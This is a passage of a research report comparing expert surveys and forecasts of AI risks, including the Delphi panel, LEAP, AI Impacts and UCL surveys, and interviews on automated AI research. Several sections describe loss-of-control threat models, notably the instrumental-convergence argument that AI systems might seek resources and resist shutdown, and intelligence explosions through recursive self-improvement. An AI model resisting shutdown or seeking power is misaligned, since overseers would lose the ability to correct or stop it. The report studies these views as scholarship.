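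These differences are suggestive at best, because the scenario was vague. The team kept its description short so that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, wouldn't sway the answers. Experts might therefore have imagined measures as different as better content filters and binding international limits on AI development. Business as usual was vague too, since a panellist in 2025 could have treated European Union powers due to take effect in August 2026 as either existing practice or a new measure. The panel also did not assess particular policies, so its answers can't show which ones would achieve the expected reductions.

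### Top concerns

When panellists named their top concerns, they could include risks outside their expertise. If they had spread three choices each evenly across the list, every risk would have received 12.5%. The leading five were:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- the concentration of power (23.5%)
- disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (22.1%)
- loss of consensus reality, meaning that people no longer share a basic understanding of the facts (21.6%)
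- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

Only slightly more than a quarter of the panel considered the leading risk a top concern. The evidence of agreement is still stronger for weapons and cyberattacks than for the other risks, because they rank near the top by severity, probability and concern. Concentration of power also ranks high on all three measures.

Competitive dynamics didn't make the top five here, perhaps because panellists with only three choices preferred to name the harm that a race might cause. False information also dropped out, but two closely related risks entered the list. The study uses "false information" to mean falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, and "disinformation" to mean deliberate campaigns.

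Overreliance ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may overrate familiar risks outside their field, or may care about harms that the severity scale does not fully capture. The second explanation is plausible because the definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, as well as inappropriate trust in AI during a medical emergency. The scale has columns for deaths, money and privacy, but none for loneliness or the gradual loss of people's ability to manage without AI. A panellist could expect such harm to affect hundreds of millions of people and still have trouble rating it above "minor".

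### Surveillance, privacy and autonomous weapons

The panel's categories combine some risks that governments usually regulate separately. For example, one category covers surveillance, disinformation, censorship and propaganda. The 22.1% who chose it as a top concern may have been thinking mainly of fake videos, of governments tracking their citizens, or of both.

Loss of privacy is a separate category that covers AI systems leaking personal data or inferring private facts without consent. It ranked outside the top five for both severity and concern. The fifth-ranked risk had a mean severity of 3.44, and neither privacy nor the category containing surveillance scored higher. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, the experts put the chance of each causing a catastrophe between 5% and 10%.

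Those results may understate the panel's worries about state surveillance, because a government that used AI to control its population could also count as concentration of power, which ranked higher. The severity scale lists a "total surveillance state" as a catastrophe, so at least some of the experts who rated privacy may have considered one.

Autonomous weapons fall under the category "weapons and cyberattacks", which has a mean severity of 3.49 and a 21.0% chance of catastrophe. Those scores also cover malware and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, in everything from national weapons programmes to individuals' misuse of ordinary AI tools. An expert could therefore have scored the category highly while thinking only about hackers. In his interview with Burnham, Slattery attributed the high ranking to AI's skill at coding and the amount of infrastructure that depends on software.

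### Who is responsible, and who is vulnerable

For each risk, panellists rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they were to it and how responsible they were for dealing with it. The groups included developers of general-purpose AI, organisations that deploy AI, and "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies.

| Group | Typical vulnerability | Typical responsibility |
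|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | not stated as a range | 4 to 5 |
| People affected by AI decisions | 4 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| AI users | 4 to 5 | at most moderate (3) |

Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power or data, had a typical vulnerability of only 2. The panel considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable of fourteen economic sectors. The information sector includes publishers, broadcasters and telephone companies, which depend on people trusting what they see and read.

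Saeri and colleagues argue that this division gives developers too little reason to act. A company that delays a product to make it safer bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people, and its competitors may not wait. The team concludes that voluntary action will not be enough, and proposes regulation, liability, compulsory insurance or transparency rules to change the incentives.

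Some panellists disagreed about who should be responsible. One compared AI to a knife, arguing that manufacturers would make only blunt knives if they were more responsible for stabbings than the people who committed them. Another thought infrastructure providers should bear more responsibility, because developers often rely on a cloud platform's tools for detecting bias. The knife argument is more persuasive when a person chooses to do harm, as with fraud or abusive content, than when an AI system behaves in ways its user did not intend.

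The team's single rating of responsibility combined a group's duty to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm. A high score for governments could therefore mean that they should act, that they can, or that their inaction is part of the problem. The panel also included many governance specialists, who may have been more inclined than other experts to give governments a leading role. The result is good evidence that these experts want governments to deal with AI risks, but it doesn't show that governments can.

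### Forecasts from LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the ninth round of LEAP surveys, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute collected forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting world events). It reports each group's median answer.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event did happen, experts and superforecasters thought there was an even chance it would come by 2035 and a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031. For experts, that implies a chance of roughly 16% by 2031 (62% times one quarter).

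Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The forecasters shared the Delphi panel's concern about cyberattacks but gave more weight to accidents in ordinary systems.

The institute also asked for forecasts, under two scenarios, of a much more extreme outcome, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

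| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If progress was rapid, forecasters put the risk five times as high in their longer forecasts and more than twelve times as high in their forecast for 2030. Their main reason was that governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a disaster killed a tenth of the population. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of a catastrophe on this scale this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario.

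The institute also asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which rates countries' political systems, currently classifies China and Russia as authoritarian. Without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, the median expert expected little change. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Those who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. This supports the Delphi panel's high ranking for the concentration of power, although the question covers only changes in government, not the growing power of companies.

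The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had already chosen to withhold its Mythos model. Sceptics thought that such voluntary restraint would make state action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

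On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count towards the forecast, which leaves out restrictions on models that have already been released, so the forecast may understate governments' willingness to intervene.

### Why the two panels' figures differ

The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's median expert gave all AI-related causes together a 1% chance of causing one. Most of that gap comes from the two groups defining catastrophe differently.

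| | Delphi catastrophe | LEAP harm event | LEAP catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Over 1 million | At least 50 | Over 10% of the world's population |
| Financial loss | Over $100 billion | $100 billion | Does not count |
| Harm to rights, democracy or privacy | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Causes | Each of 24 risks separately | Any AI-driven event | Any AI-related cause |
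| Average | Mean | Median | Median |
| Estimate for about 2030 | 12.8% to 21.5% for the five most severe risks | About 16% | 0.08% (slow) or 1% (rapid) |

LEAP's threshold for deaths was a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, which is over 800 times the Delphi panel's threshold. A cyberattack that caused $100 billion in damage but killed nobody would count as a catastrophe for the Delphi panel and fall far below LEAP's threshold. The two groups could therefore give very different answers even if they agreed completely about the future.

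LEAP's smaller harm event is a closer comparison, with almost the same financial threshold as the Delphi catastrophe and a much lower one for deaths. Yet its implied probability, about 16% for any AI-driven cause, is lower than the Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone. The difference in death thresholds can't explain this, because a lower threshold should make the event more likely.

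The Delphi panel could count damage to democracy and privacy, and perhaps also losses that built up over several years. Accumulated losses from fraud, for example, could be large. Victims reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. LEAP's median expert forecast losses of $25 billion for 2026, $35 billion for 2028 and $46 billion for 2031 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion if it is rapid. Even the slow-progress forecasts would add up to more than $100 billion before 2030, although many of those crimes would probably happen without AI.

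The results also depend on how each team averaged the answers. If nine experts give a catastrophe a 1% chance and a tenth gives it 50%, the median is 1% but the mean is 5.9%. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very worried people can raise considerably. They found that experts disagreed most about how many points to put on catastrophe. Asking experts to spread 100 points over five levels may raise the figures further, because they may feel that every level should get some points.

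Some of the difference may come from the experts themselves, since Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. In LEAP, however, superforecasters thought a major harm event slightly more likely than experts did.

The Delphi percentages are therefore weak evidence of how likely a sudden disaster is by 2030. They are better evidence of which risks specialists consider most dangerous, because a broad definition of catastrophe and a worried panel would tend to raise the figures for all 24 risks. The ranking could still be distorted if some kinds of harm fit the scale better than others. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts could picture a catastrophic attack more easily than a gradual social change, which would push weapons and cyberattacks up the ranking relative to inequality or overreliance.

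## How urgent do researchers think loss of human control and extinction are?

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In the UCL survey the following summer, only 3.4% of answers named existential risk as the main worry. Both results can be true, because many researchers think a disaster is possible but worry more about something else. Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests greater urgency, especially among people at frontier AI companies, but most of it comes from small or self-selected groups.

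### Four questions about extinction

Grace and colleagues asked every respondent to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also answered one of three questions that addressed existential risk more directly.

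| What respondents estimated | Answers | Gave at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 38% | 5% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

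A small change in answers doubled the median from 5% to 10%. The share of respondents who gave 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%, but people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps once that share reaches half.

Answers to the third question were slightly higher than answers to the second, though they should have been lower, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction. Terrorists might also use it to design a virus, for example. The difference may be due to chance, or naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

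The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 16.2% to the second question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% when the question was limited to the next 100 years. The small drop suggests that respondents placed most of the risk within the next century.

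The mean probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was only 9%, even though that category is broader than extinction or disempowerment. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have reminded them of the good ones. Inconsistencies like this are a reason to treat the percentages as rough. They show that many researchers don't consider the risk negligible, but the estimates are too imprecise to reliably separate a 5% risk from a 15% one.

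Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner, but the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

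Other surveys from around the same time produced lower figures, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked AI specialists and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The specialists' median was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

### Why few researchers name extinction first

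If the AI Impacts and UCL surveys had questioned the same 100 researchers, between 38 and 51 of them would have given at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. At most seven would have named existential risk or AI alignment and control as their main worry. At least 31 would therefore have given such an outcome at least a 10% chance but named a different main worry.

Researchers can reasonably assign a substantial probability to extinction and still rank misuse as more urgent, because a probability without a time frame is weak evidence of urgency. A researcher might put the risk of extinction at 10%, expect any such disaster to happen after 2060, and have no idea how to prevent it. If she also sees students submitting invented references and criminals cloning voices, she could honestly answer "10%" in one survey and "misuse" in the other.

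The AI Impacts survey contains some direct evidence for this explanation. Respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI system may carry out people's requests literally and so fail to give them what they really want. More than half (54%) called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

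The two surveys also reached different people, and some invitees objected to the AI Impacts questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, told Scientific American he declined to take part because many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many people with his views also declined, the AI Impacts percentages are too high. The UCL question didn't mention extinction, so it better measures what researchers worry about without prompting.

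### Controllable tools or uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated why the estimates differ. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 experts took part. Two thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

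Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The clusters are loose because Field linked any two beliefs whose correlation was above 0.25 (a perfect correlation is 1), so many respondents must have held some views from each.

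Most respondents (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% thought that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because public debate can exaggerate a danger that engineers should still guard against. And 42% thought that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. The 78% figure is therefore strong evidence that these experts see catastrophic risk as part of researchers' responsibilities, but much weaker evidence that they consider it urgent.

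Many respondents didn't know the main arguments for worrying. One of these arguments depends on "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A system for designing drugs and a system for trading shares would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its work if switched off. Each might therefore seek resources and resist shutdown without any hostility to people. Field writes in his abstract that 21% of experts had heard of the term, but his detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

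Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their overseers), only 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so their worry may explain their familiarity. The links are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated.

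An experiment within the survey also counts against Field's explanation. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts: three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and he found no significant difference between the texts. The test was weak, though, because the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

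### Interviews about automating AI research

More recent worries about loss of control often concern recursive self-improvement. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) uses the term for AI that can design a more powerful version of itself, which can then do the same. If each step is faster than the last and the process no longer needs people, the result is an "intelligence explosion".

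*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

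That figure can't be generalised to all AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they looked for partly among researchers who had written papers on self-improvement and partly through their own contacts in AI safety. The count also depends on how they interpreted long conversations, and they used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants' positions for their charts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a lower count of 14 out of 25, based on a chart in Field and colleagues' study showing how many participants considered automation a serious or primary risk. Even the lower count is a majority of a well-informed group.

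Most participants worried more about the speed of AI development than about any new kind of harm. In 18 interviews, they said automated research would amplify every other AI risk, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. They raised concentration of power in six. In 16 interviews, participants expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, and the limit they mentioned most often was a shortage of computing power. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

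Company and university researchers differed most over how likely automated AI research was. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to it through steady improvements, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Company participants said they regularly discussed AI self-improvement, with their managers' encouragement. A doctoral student said that people who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

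Company researchers and academics both have reasons to be biased. Company researchers can watch unreleased systems improve, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics have less to gain from exaggeration, but they see less of the newest work and belong to a profession that rewards criticism. Company researchers are probably better judges of what AI can do now, but not necessarily of whether it will end in disaster.

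The divide may be between frontier companies and everyone else. In Field's earlier survey, the 18 people from industry were, if anything, slightly more likely than academics to think catastrophic risks are overstated. In the UCL survey, company researchers were also more likely than others to name hype as their main worry. Neither survey separated employees of frontier companies from other respondents.

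Some of the academics' doubts are now out of date. When Field and colleagues wrote up their interviews, they said AI systems couldn't yet recursively improve themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Dario Amodei, who wrote later in 2026 that recursive improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", including at Anthropic.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, traces his colleagues' caution to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising. He writes that it is now very hard to find concrete tasks that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. He also writes that some of them expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". This is one person's impression, but it fits the survey evidence that researchers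 can believe in a drastic outcome without treating it as urgent.

### Personal estimates and a new survey in 2026

Several well-known researchers gave alarming personal estimates of these risks in 2026. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

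*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects some higher estimates of extinction risk. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These figures can't be averaged because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. They also don't show what a typical researcher thinks. Field (2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero, so a journalist could support almost any story by choosing whom to quote.

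Researchers' support for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023. On 7 November 2026, Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35% chose "somewhat slower" or "much slower", while 39% chose faster progress and 27% chose the current speed.

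The difference between 35% and more than half isn't a reliable measure of how much researchers' views have changed, although the events of 2026 make a major change plausible. Grace and colleagues asked about progress across all AI projects, not frontier development alone, and didn't offer stopping as an option. A sample with more safety researchers could also produce a majority for slowing down even if nobody had changed their mind.

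### Why the signatures are not a survey

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 shared the interviewees' worry. Their statement warns that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and describes "a real risk" that AI capabilities will grow beyond people's ability to understand or control them. It adds that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The employees ask for tools to pace development, which is a weaker request than an immediate slowdown.

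Many of them have senior jobs. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief science officer. This is good evidence that the people in charge of the research also worry about losing control.

But 1,171 signatures can't show how common the concern is. The share of eligible employees who signed after seeing the statement would be 23% if 5,000 saw it, but 6% if 20,000 did. People who disagreed had no way to register their view, and those who didn't sign may have opposed the request, worried about their jobs or never opened the email. Signing is also public, so seeing a chief executive's name could encourage some employees to add theirs. A survey team would invite a known group, offer several answers and keep responses confidential.

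Signatories could also support the same text for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google wanted assurances that the technology would serve the public interest, and Christian Ryan of Anthropic was concerned for the liberties of the free world. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

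Campaigners sometimes treat such statements as evidence of consensus. In November, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Its summary begins "Experts agree" and describes the pursuit of self-improving AI as "breakneck". Some experts do agree, but in the 2025 interviews, even people who had studied the subject disagreed substantially.

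### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the best-known account of the opposing view in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, "normal" technologies that changed society profoundly but took decades to do so, because organisations had to learn to use them and rebuild their work around them. They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

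Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between what an AI system can do and how much power people give it. They argue that a very capable system isn't automatically beyond control, because its owners can limit its access, monitor it and build in ways to stop it. They think governments should prepare society to withstand many kinds of failure instead of concentrating on preventing superintelligence. The UCL team drew on the same idea when it concluded that most researchers see AI as "normal".

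The possibility of self-improving AI is the most serious challenge to the "normal technology" view. A hospital may take ten years to change how it works, but an AI company can start using a new model for its own research the day it finishes training it. Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't delay self-improvement. Defenders of the view can reply that research is also limited by computing power and the time experiments take. If those limits persist, progress may speed up without running out of control.

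This disagreement doesn't split exactly by where people work. One interviewee at a frontier company rejected the idea that self-improvement would arrive suddenly and said that it seemed "much more gradual". If he is right, smaller failures will probably come first, and governments could learn from them. But if the change is sudden, governments that wait for such failures before regulating could act too late.

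The interviewees were divided over "red lines", meaning thresholds that would trigger a major response from developers or governments. One objected that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the risk of an intelligence explosion. Almost all interviewees favoured greater transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency, because better information about AI's failures is useful whether progress is fast or slow.

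## Why do the surveys put the risks in different orders?

In October 2023, inequality ranked fourth among AI Impacts' eleven scenarios by "extreme" concern, and fifth by "extreme" and "substantial" concern combined. Eight months later, it tied for fourteenth among the UCL team's categories. Researchers are unlikely to have stopped worrying about inequality that quickly, so most of the difference probably comes from how each team asked its question, sorted the answers and chose whom to invite.

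### Naming one worry and rating several

In the UCL survey, the same people answered several kinds of question, so the results directly show how the type of question affects the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report that a large majority worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others, but only 3.8% of answers to the open question named inequality. Most respondents also thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, though only 3.9% of answers to the open question named concentration of power. Agreeing with a statement takes little effort, so the agreement questions may exaggerate both worries, but the open question clearly understates them.

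Concentration of power also received relatively high ratings as a risk in a survey of American scientists. In *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) asked scientists who had published AI papers how likely AI was to have each of five harmful effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). The American public had answered the same questions in a 2020 survey.

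| Possible effect of AI | AI scientists, 2022 | US public, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Displaces workers by automating their jobs | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Threatens personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Worsens inequality | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Changes what it means to be human | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Concentration of power came first in Bao's survey and thirteenth in the UCL open answers. One reason is that Bao's list had no item on false information, crime or loss of control. Another is that the scale measured likelihood. A scientist could be almost certain that AI will give some people too much power and still consider a less likely harm worse. Job losses came second, well above their place in the AI Impacts survey, which asked about far more drastic job scenarios.

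### Regrouping the UCL answers

A concern looks smaller when a survey splits it into narrow categories. In the UCL results, existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) all relate in some way to dangerous or uncontrollable AI. They add up to 12.0%, more than malicious use at 10.6%. Someone who grouped them this way could report that researchers worry most about losing control of AI.

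But 12.0% is a maximum, because the team could assign up to three categories to one answer. An answer saying that a superintelligent system would escape human control and kill everyone might count under advanced AI, alignment and existential risk. The shares of all the categories add up to about 137%, so the average answer had about 1.4 categories. If every answer in the control group was counted under three of the group's categories, the true share would be 4.0%.

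The table gives the possible range for four combinations. O’Donovan and colleagues published a combined figure only for the first.

| Combined worry | Categories included | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| How people use AI | malicious use, misuse, overuse, uncritical use | nearly 25% |
| The technology and its makers | hype, performance, "black box" systems, training data, concentration of power, profit motive | 7.0% to 21.1% |
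| Dangerous or uncontrollable AI | existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, disempowerment | 4.0% to 12.0% |
| Power of companies and other dominant actors | concentration of power, profit motive, technology companies | 3.9% to 9.2% |

Misuse again ranks first, above the highest possible figure for any other row. Its four categories add up to 26.8%, so counting overlapping answers only once lowered its total by only about two percentage points. A similar proportional reduction would leave the control group at about 11%, slightly above malicious use alone. The control group's reduction might well be larger, though, because answers about superintelligence, control and extinction are especially likely to overlap.

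Some answers in the control group may also have little to do with losing control. The team's example for advanced AI is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", and its definition of disempowerment includes the loss of meaning through automation. The misuse group is just as mixed, combining criminals with people who trust AI too readily, and a government would need different measures for each. The open answers therefore show that harm from people's use of AI, taken broadly, is the larger worry, but not whether more researchers worry about criminals or about uncontrollable AI.

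### Percentages, odds and time frames

Wording can greatly change estimates of extinction risk. The best-known evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, where Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed 912 college graduates alongside their 2022 forecasting tournament. Most of these graduates came from Britain and the United States, according to Bridget Williams, writing with the institute. When asked for percentages, they gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100, and 2% that AI would be the cause.

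In a follow-up, the team asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". It first gave them ten example probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States. The median answer for extinction was now 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, it was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

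The team changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. It does suggest that wording affects the size of estimates more than it affects how the risks compare. AI accounted for two fifths of the estimated extinction risk when the graduates answered in percentages and half when they answered in odds.

The graduates probably had no settled estimate. Their median forecast for human extinction was 2500, yet they expected only 9 billion more people to be born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion births would take roughly 70 years.

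It is unknown whether AI researchers would be as easy to sway. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace writes that she knows of only one observation of this effect. She argues that a researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001%, but felt obliged to enter a whole number, would type 0 or 1 instead of 5. That is a good reply to the idea that respondents entered "5%" when they meant a tiny number, but it is less convincing if a percentage scale leads people without a firm opinion to form a higher estimate. Against that possibility, Grace points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents.

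When AI researchers forecast dates, their answers depend on the format of the question. In the first AI Impacts survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some respondents gave the years by which an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and others gave its chance of happening within 10, 25 and 50 years. The two formats should have produced the same forecast, but they didn't. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, quote Karger as saying that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

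Karger's next project showed how much the time frame matters. His team brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work, they largely understood one another's arguments but still disagreed almost as much as before.

Yet they gave similar answers when the team asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of disasters, which included AI causing the human population to fall by at least half. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous. The surveys of researchers and experts also use different time frames: five years for the Delphi panel, thirty for AI Impacts' eleven scenarios, and no limit for two of its three extinction questions. Slow-moving dangers will rank higher when the time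 frame is longer.

### Who was invited and who answered

Three of the large surveys recruited researchers in different ways.

| | UCL, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 | Bao, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received invitations | Authors of AI-related papers in an online archive | Authors at six leading AI venues | US corresponding authors of AI-related papers |
| Number contacted | 99,516 | 18,459 | 29,655 |
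| Responses reported | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (15%) | 2,352 (8%) |
| Payment | None | $50 | None |

The 4.3% for UCL counts only the answers that the team analysed, unlike the 7.6% that the team reported. About 30% of the people who started the UCL survey didn't finish it, compared with 5% for AI Impacts, so people who left because they disliked the questions could have affected UCL's results more. O'Donovan and colleagues then excluded a fifth of the completed UCL surveys. They say that they required a "yes" on the consent form, but they don't explain why this would exclude so many.

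A low response rate could easily change the order of risks that are less than a percentage point apart, but it is less likely to explain larger differences. For existential risk to tie with malicious use in the UCL survey, researchers who would have named existential risk must have been only about a third as likely to respond as those who would have named malicious use.

The choice of whom to invite can affect a survey's results more than nonresponse does. The self-selected Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a mean estimate of existential risk about three times that of AI Impacts' respondents. The UCL and AI Impacts samples do not differ in this way, but UCL invited a broader group that included many scientists who apply AI in other fields. These scientists may know more about AI's misuse in hospitals or schools and less about the newest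 models. The effect on the rankings is unclear because neither team asked the other's questions.

### Criticism and defence of the AI Impacts surveys

Some critics suspect that AI Impacts' funding influenced its results. Scientific American reported that the group had received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any funder. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, to reduce non-response bias. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then feel obliged to introduce it.

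This is a persuasive answer to any suggestion of dishonesty, but funders may still have a subtler influence by preferring teams that already consider extinction worth asking about. The UCL team also had views. O'Donovan and colleagues argue early in their paper that the field of AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of more immediate ones. The wording of each team's questions is better evidence of bias than the team's motives are.

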